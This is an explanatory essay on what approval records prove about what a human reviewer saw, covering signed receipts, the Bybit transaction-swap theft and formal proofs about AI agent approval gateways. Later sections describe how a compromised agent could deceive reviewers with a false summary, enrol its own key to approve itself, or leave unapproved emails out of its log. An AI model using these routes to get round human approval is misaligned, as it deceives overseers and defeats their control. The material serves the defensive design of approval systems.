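# Reconstructing what a human reviewer was shown before approving an automated decision

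## What does a recorded approval prove?

Many organisations let software propose an action and have a person decide whether it goes ahead. For example, an accounts system prepares a payment and a manager releases it. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps on someone's behalf, might draft an email or prepare to delete a file, then wait for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in production relied on some form of approval while running.

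The reviewer is the person who approves or refuses the decision. The approval record is whatever the system stores afterwards to show that the reviewer said yes. It may be a single database field or a file with a cryptographic signature. Relying parties are the people and institutions that then act on the record, such as a bank that pays out, an auditor who signs off the accounts, or a court that assigns a loss. Most of the difficulty with approval records arises because relying parties never saw the reviewer's screen.

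### From proposal to execution

Schrock (2026), in *Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts*, imagines a screen that reads "approve invoice, $1.00" while the data underneath orders a wire of $82,000 to account X. (The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force. It lapses after six months and has no formal standing.)

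The proposing system writes the action as structured data: a wire, $82,000, account X. Software then produces a readable text, called the rendering, and displays it on the reviewer's screen. The software may compute that text from the action or use a description that the proposing system supplied separately. In this example, the text comes from a source other than the action, and the screen shows a one-dollar invoice. The reviewer sees a trivial bill and presses approve. A key, perhaps on the reviewer's phone, then signs a short fingerprint of the structured data. The payment system receives the data and the signature, verifies the signature and wires $82,000.

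In a display-signature mismatch, every cryptographic step works, but the signature covers something other than what the reviewer agreed to. A bug or a stale page could cause this without an attacker. Schrock regards the resulting record as worse than having none. That seems right, at least from the reviewer's side, because the reviewer has to explain away a valid signature as well as dispute the operator's word.

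Substitution after approval, where the system executes something other than the action that the key signed, is a separate failure with its own remedies.

### Digests, canonical form and signatures

The fingerprint is a digest, a fixed-length string that a hash function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one character gives an unrelated digest, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same digest. A digest can therefore stand in for the data, because anyone who receives the data later can recompute the digest and compare. But a reviewer can't read the action from the digest, or even tell $1 from $82,000, so software has to display the action on a screen.

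A digest depends on exact bytes, and that causes a practical problem. JSON, the text format in which most such systems write structured data, allows fields in any order, optional spaces, and either 4.50 or 4.5 for the same number. A program reading two such versions treats them as equal, while a hash function gives them different digests. Two honest parties could therefore hash the same wire and disagree. The cure is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each piece of data. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set one out in 2020, also under the number RFC 8785. Their procedure removes the spaces between elements, sorts field names at every level of nesting (lists keep their order), writes numbers and special characters in one prescribed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8. An action in this form is a canonical action. Cut down to its essentials,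 the wire looks like this:

```
{"action_type":"wire.release","parameters":{"amount":"82000.00","beneficiary":"account X","currency":"USD"}}
```

The amount is written as text, in quotation marks, because the scheme handles bare numbers in a floating-point format that rounds. In the specification's worked example, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Rundgren and colleagues recommend text for numbers that need more precision. But the scheme leaves text unchanged, so "82000.00" and "82000" produce different digests for the same sum, and a system has to use one convention from the start.

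Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes floating-point numbers in Python's style instead of the RFC's. When Kodathala and colleagues tested it, three of their five sample numbers would have hashed differently in a verifier written in another language. This is the safer kind of error, because it makes genuine approvals fail verification but doesn't let false ones pass.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. The private key turns a digest into a signature, anyone with the public key can check that signature against that digest, and without the private key forgery is impractical. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, a companion draft, applies this in two layers:

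- h = SHA-256(JCS(action))
- c = SHA-256(JCS(context)), where the context contains h
- signature = Sign(private key, c)

The context is a small record containing the action's digest, an identifier for the approver, the policy in force, the party expected to rely on the evidence, an expiry time and a nonce (a random value used only once). If the amount changes from $82,000 to $82,001, h changes, so c changes, and the old signature no longer verifies.

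For the private key, the draft recommends a passkey on a phone or a hardware security key, which signs only after a fingerprint, face or PIN check. The device adds some data to c before signing, but this doesn't change the logic. Kodathala and colleagues stress that the device signs what it receives without displaying it, so the reviewer sees whatever the web page shows. The mathematics above doesn't guarantee that the software displaying the action and the component signing it use the same action.

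### A logged click and a signed receipt

Most approvals involve no signature. According to Schrock, the typical record is a click in a workflow tool, stored in a database that the operator of the approval system can change. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the frameworks inside which developers run AI agents, and reported that these also store approvals unsigned, as true-or-false values or similar flags.

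A recorded approval may be accurate, but an outsider still has to take the operator's word that the click happened, that the named reviewer made it, and that the action now stored with it in the database is the same one that was stored with it at the time.

A signed receipt removes part of this dependence. In Schrock's format, it contains the full action, each approver's context and signature, a note that the system has used the approval so that it can't be used again, and proof that the receipt appears in a log signed by its operator. An auditor with the right public keys can check all this offline by recomputing h from the action and c from the context, verifying the signature, confirming that whoever proposed the action did not also approve it, and checking the log proof and the times. The $82,000 wire passes every check. The auditor now knows, without needing the operator's database,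 that a particular key signed an order to send $82,000 to account X.

The value of a signed approval as evidence depends on who holds the signing key. An earlier version of Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* describes three kinds of custody: the key is kept in the reviewer's own hardware, in software on the reviewer's side, or by the operator, who signs on the reviewer's behalf after a login. Under that draft, relying parties are to treat a receipt signed with an operator-held key as the operator's assertion, which makes it only slightly stronger evidence than a logged click.

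The receipt alone also doesn't prove whose key made the signature. It links the signature to an identifier, and a directory links that identifier to a person. An operator with sole control of the directory can't forge the manager's signature, but it can enrol its own key under the manager's name, and receipts signed with that key will still verify.

Someone who steals a signing key can also backdate a receipt, so Schrock asks for independent evidence of when it was signed, such as an earlier log entry or an outside timestamp, wherever the order of events matters.

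### Four questions for an auditor

"The manager approved it" can mean several things, so an auditor does better to ask separately what the screen showed, what the key signed, what the system executed, and what the reviewer understood. The table compares the common kinds of record on these questions. One of them is the display attestation, a signed statement by the approving software or device that it showed a given rendering of a given action.

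| Record | Shown | Signed | Executed | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged click | Only if the operator kept the screen text, and on the operator's word | Nothing | No | No |
| Signed receipt | No | The exact action | No, only that the system marked the approval as used | No |
| Signed receipt with display attestation | A checkable claim, as reliable as the software or device that made it | The exact action | No, as for the receipt alone | No |
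| Ledger of the executing system | No | No | Yes, if the ledger is sound | No |

For the wire, the receipt establishes what the key signed but not what the reviewer was shown, which is what any dispute would be about. Schrock requires the signing software to draw its text from the exact action the digest covers, never from a separate description. Software that followed this rule would have shown the reviewer $82,000, but the draft concedes that verifying a receipt doesn't reveal whether the software followed it. Part of the remedy is a deterministic renderer, a program that always turns the same canonical action into the same text, so that an auditor can run it again later.

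A receipt also doesn't prove that the payment was made. It records that the approval has been used, but the money may not have moved. To check, the auditor compares the signed action with the bank's ledger. If both show $82,000 to account X, the bank did what the signed action specified, but the match doesn't show what the reviewer saw on screen.

None of these records proves that the reviewer understood what was shown. Scheibelhofer (2001), in *What You See Is What You Sign*, proposed that signing systems check whether the user reads the document's language, is colour-blind, or has the education that the text demands. The paper also considers forcing users to page through everything before they sign, but partly withdraws the idea because a boss who signs what an assistant has prepared does not want to read the same documents every time. Even a flawless record of what was on that boss's screen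 would be weak evidence of what the boss took in. The best available evidence is indirect. Schrock suggests watching how long reviewers take, since a reviewer who signs almost as soon as the request arrives has probably not read the document.

### "What you see is what you sign"

The worry is older than AI agents. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named it in a 1998 article, "WYSIWYS? What you see is what you sign?", written with legally binding signatures for pan-European projects in mind. Cryptomathic, which Landrock founded and where Pedersen was chief technology officer, credits them with coining the phrase in its *What is WYSIWYS?*. The phrase means that a signing system should show signers what their signature will cover, and that the document should contain nothing hidden that could later change its meaning.

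At that time people mostly had contracts and certificates in mind. The European Union adopted a directive on electronic signatures in December 1999, so the choice of file format could now have legal consequences. Scheibelhofer pointed out that a Word or HTML document may contain macros that display different information depending on the date, or white text on a white background, so that a person signs words they have never seen. Scheibelhofer proposed signing only the raw data and keeping the display instructions in a separate stylesheet, signed by a trusted authority. A ministry might issue the stylesheet for sales contracts, so that not even the person who wrote a contract could influence how it looked. This proposal is close to what Schrock proposes for payments 25 years later, and it has the same weak point, because it leaves the security of the hardware and the operating system to the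 people who build them.

Josang and Alfayyadh argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature is only as secure as the platform that produces it, and that a faulty platform can wrongly make a signer liable or wrongly free them from liability. Both could happen with the wire. A reviewer who saw $1.00 may be held liable for $82,000. A reviewer who saw $82,000 and approved it carelessly can later claim that the screen showed $1.00, and the receipt can't disprove it. Operators therefore also have reason to want evidence of what the screen showed.

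The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) governs electronic signatures, including the devices that create the most trusted kind. Under its annex *Requirements for Qualified Electronic Signature Creation Devices*, a device must not alter the data to be signed or prevent it from being shown to the signatory before signing. The annex doesn't require the device itself to display anything, so a smart card with no screen would seem to comply with this rule.

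Soderstrom (2014), in *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents*, describes a gap between the bits that a signature applies to and the higher-level representation that users see. After examining a sample of real applications, Soderstrom judged the problem still unsolved. It remained unsolved in February 2025, when signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction after their screens showed an incorrect description of it.

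## What happened when Bybit's signers saw one transaction and signed another?

On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. Within minutes, attackers emptied the sending wallet of about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. They didn't steal the signers' keys or break any cryptography. The FBI blamed a group linked to the North Korean state, and Bybit has since sued North Korea in a US federal court and won a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets (Bybit, 2026). It was the largest recorded cryptocurrency theft at the time, but *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) cites an estimated loss of $6.3 billion at the exchange Binance in October 2026.

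### The wallet, the web page and the devices

Bybit held the ether in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and releases them under fixed rules. It was a multisignature wallet, so it carried out an instruction only if at least three authorised people had signed it. The contract came from Safe, a company that also ran Safe{Wallet}, the web page Bybit's staff used to operate the wallet.

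Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) describe the normal procedure in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. One signer fills in a transaction on the web page and signs it. Safe's server stores the transaction with that signature and lists it as pending. The other signers open the same page on their own computers, read the description and sign in turn. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can submit them to the network, because the contract checks the signatures, not who sent them.

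The private keys were stored on Ledger hardware devices, each with a small screen. The page sent the transaction to the device, where the signer confirmed it. Each signer therefore had two displays to look at, with a full description on the computer and whatever the device could show.

A Safe wallet consists of two contracts, a proxy and an implementation. The proxy holds the money but contains almost no logic. Its first storage slot contains the address of the implementation contract, which checks signatures and moves funds. The proxy runs every request through whichever contract is at that address, so anyone who can change the slot controls the wallet.

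### From altered code to an empty wallet

The attackers began with Safe, not with Bybit. Bybit hired two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, to investigate, and their findings together with Safe's own give this sequence:

- 4 February: attackers compromised the laptop of a Safe developer, according to Safe's preliminary findings in heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. They stole temporary keys to Safe's account with Amazon Web Services, which hosted the files for the web page.
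- 5 to 17 February: they explored that account, by the timeline in Elastic's *Bit ByBit*.
- 19 February, 15:29:25 UTC: they replaced one of the page's JavaScript files, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. Verichains gave this time in a passage that The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes.
- 21 February, 14:13:35 UTC: Bybit made its next transaction from the wallet, and the altered code acted on it.
- Two minutes after the transaction: the attackers uploaded clean versions of the files, as Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports from Sygnia's analysis.
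- 21 February, 14:16:11 UTC: the time that CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* gives for the draining of the wallet.

The altered code, which Rivas and colleagues reprint, is only a few lines long. It first checked whether the wallet was one of two listed addresses. One was Bybit's, and Sygnia thought the other probably belonged to the attackers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Safe's other customers got a page that worked normally. For Bybit, the code did the following:

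1. It copied the transaction that the signer had on screen.
2. It replaced the destination, the amount, the type of operation, the attached data and a fee setting with the attackers' values.
3. It sent the altered transaction to the device for signing.
4. It put the original transaction back, attached the new signature and passed both on to Safe's server.

Because the code put the original transfer back, the next signer's page also listed an ordinary transfer. But Safe's server now held a transfer with a signature that didn't match it. Checking the signature against the transfer would have exposed the swap before any money moved. Rivas and colleagues infer that the server accepted the mismatch, and they found that the current version rejects such a proposal. The check would have stopped this code, but perhaps not the attackers, who controlled the page and could have changed its display in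 another way.

### What the signers saw and what they signed

The table compares the two renderings with the data that the keys signed.

| | Web page | Hardware device | Signed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | The attackers' contract, if the device could list the fields | The attackers' contract |
| Amount | The intended sum of ether | Zero, on the same condition | Zero |
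| Type of operation | Ordinary transfer | The number 1 in place of 0, on the same condition | Delegatecall |
| Effect | Money moves within Bybit | Not stated in words | The wallet gets a new controlling contract |
| Basis for this account | Recovered code and Bybit's statements | Reconstruction on other equipment | The blockchain's public record |

The signed transaction made the wallet run a function in the attackers' contract by delegatecall, which executes another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own and so lets that code rewrite the wallet's storage. The function had the same name and arguments as a standard token transfer, but it moved no money and only wrote a new address into the proxy's first storage slot. From then on the proxy ran the attackers' code, which let them withdraw everything without another signature from Bybit.

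The device column is the least certain because Rivas and colleagues had no record of what the devices displayed. They compared the genuine and altered requests in MetaMask, a wallet that runs in the browser, and also showed the message on a hardware device from another maker, Trezor. Both can read EIP-712, Ethereum's format for signing messages with named fields. A signer with such equipment would have seen an unfamiliar address, a long string of hexadecimal characters and the operation number 1, which indicates a delegatecall. Rivas and colleagues thought it easy to mistake one request for the other. Even the operation number was a poor warning, because Bybit had made a genuine delegatecall in January to move another token.

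If their devices couldn't read the transaction's format, Bybit's signers would have had to sign blind. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* defines blind signing as approving unreadable data because the wallet can't decode the transaction. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers signed blind, but they also describe this as a failure to check the contents carefully. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* likewise faults them for not verifying the full details on the device. Signing blind and failing to check carefully are different failings, and a signer can hardly be blamed for the first. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of Binance, asked within days whether the signers had signed blind or had not verified properly, and the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

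### Three signers, one web page

Requiring three signatures protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen key. It protects against deception only to the extent that the signers use different sources of information. If a false description deceived each signer one time in ten, independently of the others, it would deceive all three one time in a thousand. At Bybit the chances weren't independent, because everyone read the transaction from the same page, so a fourth signer using that page would have added little protection. Sygnia found the altered code on every machine that had started or signed the transaction.

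The devices were supposed to give the signers an independent view of the transaction, because any change the altered page made to the data a device signed would also change the data the device could display. But the screens on the three devices were unreadable, so they didn't make up for the false web page.

Syed and colleagues propose a stricter rule under which every group able to produce a signature includes at least one participant that decodes the exact bytes for itself and compares them with an instruction obtained separately. In their design, this participant is a program that stops the withdrawal if it finds anything it can't interpret. Rivas and colleagues more modestly suggest an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed policies. They also argue that Bybit needed a simpler contract. A wallet that could only send ether and tokens would have had no delegatecall for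 the attackers to use, and its requests would have been easier to display readably.

### How investigators recovered what the page had displayed

By the time investigators looked at Safe's website, it was serving clean code. On the evening of the theft, Safe announced that its logs showed no unauthorized access. The security blogger adnanthekhan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, writes that such a statement can be technically true if the company has failed to detect the change. Early reports, including one from The Block, pointed to infected signing devices, which would have made the loss look like Bybit's fault.

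Sygnia found the altered JavaScript in the Chrome caches on the three signers' computers, where the browser keeps copies of downloaded files so that pages load faster. Header data indicated that the file had last changed shortly before the attack. Public web archives had also captured Safe's files twice on 19 February, and only the later copy contained the malicious code.

Neither the signers' browser caches nor the archived copy was enough alone. The caches could not rule out that malware on Bybit's computers had planted the file. The archive had no connection with those computers and had fetched the same code from Safe, so the change must have happened on Safe's side. The archived copy showed what Safe served on 19 February, but not what the signers' browsers ran two days later.

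The Block reported that Safe, in a statement on 26 February, accepted that a compromised developer machine had led to "the proposal of a disguised malicious transaction". Bybit stressed that the two firms it had paid to investigate had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Bybit had an obvious interest in that finding, so Safe's admission, which went against its own interest, is better evidence.

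Nobody had kept either set of files for this purpose. Browsers routinely discard or replace cached files, and one more visit to the restored page might have overwritten the evidence. The archive happened to capture the page before and after the change. The attackers had deleted their malware and the command history from the developer's laptop, and Safe warned that its reconstruction would therefore have gaps.

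Without the caches and the archive, investigators would still have had the blockchain's record of valid signatures on a transaction that replaced the controlling contract, and three signers' statements that their screens had shown something else. They might also have found the stored transfer in Safe's database, with signatures that didn't match it. That would have confirmed a swap, but not whether it began at Safe or on Bybit's machines. Some traces of the intrusion survived in Safe's cloud account, so investigators might eventually have learned who deceived the signers in the $1.5 billion theft, but it could have taken a long time.

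The recovered files contain the page's code but no record of what appeared on screen. Rivas and colleagues infer from the code that the page displayed the intended transfer, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the same on the signers' behalf. These two accounts are about the best evidence available of what the signers saw.

### Clear signing

The wallet industry's answer is clear signing, in which the wallet displays a transaction in words that a person can check before approving it. Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023, and *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common format for it a year before Bybit lost its ether. The format supplies information that the transaction data lacks. A transaction might contain the number 1000000 without indicating which token it counts or where the decimal point goes, so even a wallet that splits the data into fields can't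 show the user that this means one US dollar's worth of a token.

ERC-7730 supplies what is missing in a small file called a descriptor, normally written by the developers of the contract. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* goes through the one for Tether, a token tied to the dollar. The descriptor lists the addresses of the Tether contract, gives the token's abbreviation (USDT) and its six decimal places, and attaches the word "Send" to the contract's transfer function. When a transaction arrives, the wallet confirms that its destination is one of the listed addresses and matches the function by a four-byte code at the start of the data. It then formats each field as the descriptor prescribes. The user sees:

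```
Send
Amount   1 USDT
To       vitalik.eth
```

The attackers had named their function after the standard token transfer, so it had the same four-byte code as Tether's transfer function. A wallet that relied on that code alone could have described the takeover as a transfer of zero tokens. Under ERC-7730's address check, a wallet couldn't apply another contract's descriptor to the attackers' contract, because the descriptor wouldn't list that contract's address.

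Clear signing would probably have helped prevent the theft, but the format has a weakness in how it handles embedded instructions. The attackers' instruction sat inside a larger message to the Safe contract. To display it readably, the wallet needs a second descriptor, for the contract that the instruction calls. If the wallet finds none, Castillo and colleagues allow it to show a digest of the instruction instead. Bybit's signers would then have seen an unknown address and an unreadable string where they expected a payment to their own wallet. That should have made them stop, but someone would still have had to notice the discrepancy and refuse to sign.

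A false descriptor could also label a dangerous transaction as harmless, and Castillo and colleagues warn that attackers will try to plant misleading files in any descriptor registry. A companion standard, ERC-8176, therefore lets auditors sign statements that a descriptor faithfully represents its contract, and each wallet chooses which auditors to trust. Rozwarski and Forshtat, who both co-wrote ERC-7730, disagree in the discussion thread *EIP-7730* about how to handle a malicious descriptor. Rozwarski wants auditors to withdraw their statements, after which the wallet would not clear-sign. Forshtat wants a separate "removed - malicious" status, so that a wallet can distinguish a known fraud from a contract that nobody has described. Forshtat seems to have the better case, since users who often meet undescribed contracts will learn to click past the warning for them.

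The descriptor accompanies the transaction but is not part of it. Recomputing what a device displayed therefore requires both the signed data and the version of the descriptor that the wallet used.

On 12 May 2026 Ledger handed stewardship of the standard to the Ethereum Foundation. The launch announcement, *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), named the Bybit theft among the losses that blind signing had contributed to. The foundation now hosts the registry, and wallet makers including Trezor, MetaMask and Fireblocks are taking part. In the week of the launch, Bankless' *Ethereum's Fix for Blind Signing* counted more than 40 protocols with published descriptors. Sourcify lists working implementations from Ledger, Trezor and the software wallet Ambire.

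Coverage is still patchy because it depends on developers choosing to write descriptors and wallet makers choosing to support them. The specification remains a draft. It has deprecated version 1 of the format, but Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* still gives that version as the target for Ledger's own tools. A wallet must reject a descriptor in a major version that it doesn't support. For transactions from another company's wallet software, Ledger's devices show the readable text from a descriptor only if that company has a clear-signing agreement with Ledger.

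## Why does checking the signature not reveal the mismatch?

The contract that held Bybit's ether checked the signatures on the takeover transaction and, as designed, accepted them because they were valid for the data it received. An auditor who repeated the check today would get the same result. A more careful check wouldn't help, because no input to a signature check depends on what a screen displayed.

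### The inputs to a signature check

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which US federal agencies follow, specifies how to verify a signature. The verifier obtains the signer's public key, computes the digest of the signed data, and runs an algorithm on the key, the digest, the signature and, in some schemes, public parameters. The algorithm returns yes or no. Before relying on a yes, the verifier needs three assurances, all concerning the key: who the signer is, that the public key is mathematically valid, and that the signer held the private key at the time.

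W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, lists more than twenty steps for checking a response, but none establishes what the web page displayed. The website confirms, among other things, that the response contains the challenge it sent (in an approval system, the value that commits to the action), that a person was present, and that the signature covers the device's data and a digest of the browser's data. The closest step checks the origin, the web address of the page that asked for the signature, which establishes whose page it was. Bybit's signers didn't use passkeys, but an origin check would have passed there too, because the altered code came from Safe's own site.

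### Two worlds with the same records

In the $82,000 wire example, the manager's screen could correctly read "wire $82,000 to account X" or falsely read "approve invoice, $1.00". If the manager approves, the same steps follow in either case. The page sends the phone the same challenge, the phone signs it, the operator's server adds the same line to its log, and the bank pays out $82,000.

An auditor arrives later and reads the records. The argument then runs:

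1. The auditor's verdict depends only on the records.
2. The records are the action, its context, the signature and the log, and software can produce all of them without reading the screen.
3. The honest world and the false world can therefore leave identical records.
4. Identical records lead to the same verdict.
5. "The screen was honest" is wrong in the false world, and "the screen was false" is wrong in the honest one.

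Let R(w) be the records left in world w, and let V be the rule the auditor applies to them. If R(honest) = R(false), then V(R(honest)) = V(R(false)) for any V. The auditor therefore reaches the same verdict in both worlds, and the only verdict that is never wrong is that the records are not enough to answer the question.

Some signature schemes mix in a random number, so signing the same data twice would rarely produce the same bytes. But the random number doesn't depend on what the screen showed, so an auditor can't use it to learn what the reviewer saw.

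A better objection is to the third step, since real deceptions often leave traces. Safe's server, for instance, held a transfer whose signature didn't match it. That mismatch resulted from how the attackers wrote their code. If the page had stored the malicious transaction openly and shown each signer a false description of it, the server's records would have been consistent. The argument therefore depends on which records are examined, and an auditor has to ask whether a false screen would have changed each one.

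An accurate screen can still be more likely than a false one. If a company has released ten thousand wire transfers and knows of one false screen, a receipt picked at random probably comes from an accurate screen. But the auditor's confidence rests on the company's history, and would be the same if this receipt came from a false screen. That history is least useful in a dispute, because nobody picks disputed approvals at random.

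### A record that breaks the tie

To determine what the reviewer saw, an auditor needs a record that would have been different if the screen had shown something else. The browser caches at Bybit came close. They did not contain a picture of the screen, but they held a file that would have been different if the code had not been tampered with. A camera pointed at the monitor would provide better evidence, as would a log kept by the component that draws the text.

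The record must also come from a source that whoever falsified the screen couldn't control. Schrock concedes that a malicious signing program can attest to the expected text while displaying something else, so the display attestation would be the same whether or not the screen showed that text. The attestation is more useful against a bug, because a program that accurately records the wrong text it displayed leaves evidence of the error. The manager's testimony has a similar weakness, because a manager who saw the correct text but later regretted the approval could give the same account.

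### What a machine-checked proof has to assume

Kodathala and colleagues prove the same limit formally. They built an approval gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that runs on a separate host the agent can't control. The gateway writes the agent's proposed action in canonical form, computes an approval card from it, and serves the card to a page on the reviewer's phone. The phone signs a challenge that commits to the action's digest. The gateway then executes only the action it stored. If the agent sends a changed version after the approval, the gateway rejects it and nothing runs.

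They described this protocol to Tamarin, a program that either proves that a property holds in every possible run of a protocol or returns an attack. The model assumes the cryptography is unbreakable. It lets the agent choose every action and every word of explanation, read all the gateway's replies and signatures, and send the gateway any message. The proofs cover any number of approvals.

The property that matters most to a relying party is effect binding: if an action executes, the reviewer approved that same action beforehand. Tamarin proves it for ASU under three hypotheses:

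- The reviewer decides from the trusted fields of the card, which the gateway computes from the action. The card also carries the agent's own explanation, under a label that marks it as untrusted, and the reviewer doesn't rely on that.
- Key enrollment is closed, so only the person who holds the device can register the first key in that person's name.
- The page is honest, meaning that the card it shows matches the challenge it hands to the device.

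Kodathala and colleagues then removed one hypothesis at a time and left everything else alone. Each time, Tamarin returned an attack.

| Hypothesis removed | Attack that Tamarin returned | Guarantees that fail | Guarantees that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides from the trusted fields | The agent writes "send 5 to alice" on a payment of 500 to the attacker | The reviewer approved what executed; an "approved" status means the reviewer approved that action | The reviewer's key signed the digest, and an outsider can verify this |
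| Enrollment is closed | The agent registers its own key for someone who has none, then approves its own actions | The reviewer approved what executed; the reviewer's key signed it; an outsider can verify this; standing permissions stay within what the reviewer allowed | Each approval works only once |
| The page is honest | The page shows one card and has the device sign the challenge for another | The reviewer approved what executed; a valid receipt means the reviewer agreed | The reviewer's key signed the digest, and an outsider can verify this |

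They checked 53 lemmas (the individual statements that Tamarin proves or refutes) across ASU and several weaker designs, and every verdict matched their prediction. Some of the lemmas show only that approvals and executions can happen in the model. These lemmas rule out a protocol that satisfies the safety properties trivially because nothing ever executes.

The proof that the reviewer's key signed the challenge holds even if the page is dishonest, because it doesn't depend on the page. The gateway executes an action only after verifying a signature on a challenge that commits to that action. Only the reviewer's private key could have made that signature, and the key is in the device, so the device signed that challenge, whoever delivered it. A dishonest page can control which challenge the device receives, but it can't turn a signature on one challenge into a signature on another.

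A valid signature shows that the device signed the challenge. It shows that the reviewer approved the action only if the card on the screen described the action in that challenge, and the page alone connects the two. In Tamarin's attack, two approvals are pending. The page displays the card for the harmless action but gives the device the challenge for the harmful action. The reviewer confirms, and the harmful action executes with a valid receipt.

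Kodathala and colleagues therefore claim non-repudiation (a signer can't credibly deny a signature) only at the level of the key. A manager in this position can truthfully deny having agreed to the wire transfer, even though they can't deny that the phone signed it.

An agent can't mount this attack on ASU by itself, because the gateway serves the approval page and rejects the agent's credentials there. The attacker must control the page, as the Bybit attackers controlled Safe's. But many agent frameworks run the approval prompt inside the agent's own process, so a compromised agent already controls the prompt.

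The proof covers the model, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway. For example, the proof assumes that two different actions never produce the same card. Kodathala and colleagues tested this assumption in the code but did not prove it.

### Why a narrated summary passes one test and fails the other

One of the weaker designs in the analysis puts a narrated summary, written by the agent itself, on the card. The rest of the system stays sound. The gateway still puts the real action in canonical form, the phone signs the action's digest, and the gateway executes only that action.

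Suppose the agent proposes the $82,000 wire but describes it as "approve invoice, $1.00". The page displays that description unaltered. The manager approves it, and the phone signs the wire's digest. The design satisfies signature binding, which requires that the reviewer's key signed the digest of any action that executes. It fails effect binding because the manager never approved the wire.

This design would pass an audit that checks only signatures. Tamarin also confirms that each approval works only once and that an outsider can verify the signature. The design has the same failures as ASU with a reviewer who ignores the trusted fields, because someone who reads only the agent's explanation is using a narrated summary, whatever else is on the card.

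An exact copy of the screen wouldn't always help when the reviewer saw a narrated summary. Kodathala and colleagues tested a form prompt in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The prompt passes on whatever text the tool's server supplies. A payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced byte-for-byte identical prompts, and both payments went through after the user accepted. An auditor with one of those prompts couldn't tell which payment it was for.

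### The case of the March emails

The same reasoning applies to claims about many approvals at once. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a firm that states that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the firm has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a decision rule. The audit then gives one of three verdicts:

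- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every covered action, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: neither of these, and the auditor names the missing record.

The third verdict comes from an earlier paper, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proves that leaving a single required field out of a log's format can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains. For any rule about what reviewers must see, the text on the screen is one of those required fields.

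Zhao's example is invented for teaching. A firm's policy covers emails with attachments that its agent sends to outsiders in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The agent keeps a log, the firm's authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

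| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| Three logs that agree on the recipient and attachment of one email, with a prior grant | This email complied |
| A delivered email with a confirmation from the agent's chat window, and a complete grant log with no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
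| An email with no reference to a grant, and a grant log lost for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

One bad email is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires matching every delivery in March to a grant. The fourth row also shows why "undecidable" should be a separate verdict. The grant may have been in the lost log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

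Zhao proves a general version of the two-worlds argument and uses it to distinguish two properties of a log: integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the agent wrote them, and completeness, which means that every event has an entry. In the first world, the claim is true and the agent's log is signed and hash-chained. The second world is the same except that the agent also sends one unapproved email by a route no one else records and leaves it out of its log. The log's entries are identical in both worlds, so every signature and hash still verifies in the second, even though the claim is false there. An auditor who reads only that log can therefore never safely return "supported".

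The model assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, which favors the firm. It also assumes that the mail gateway and the authorization server accurately record whatever reaches them.

Even for the email that complied, the logs don't establish what the approver saw. The authorization server logged that a user called alvarez approved a grant for that recipient, but its approval page could have displayed a different one. The email still complied because the firm's policy requires only an approved grant. If the policy also required that the approver be shown the true recipient, the same three logs would not be enough to determine whether this email complied.

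### Would a stronger log help?

The usual way to protect the log better is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An operator who controls the whole log can still rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, also notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its end cut off looks like a complete, shorter log. Regularly depositing the latest digest with someone outside the organisation solves both problems.

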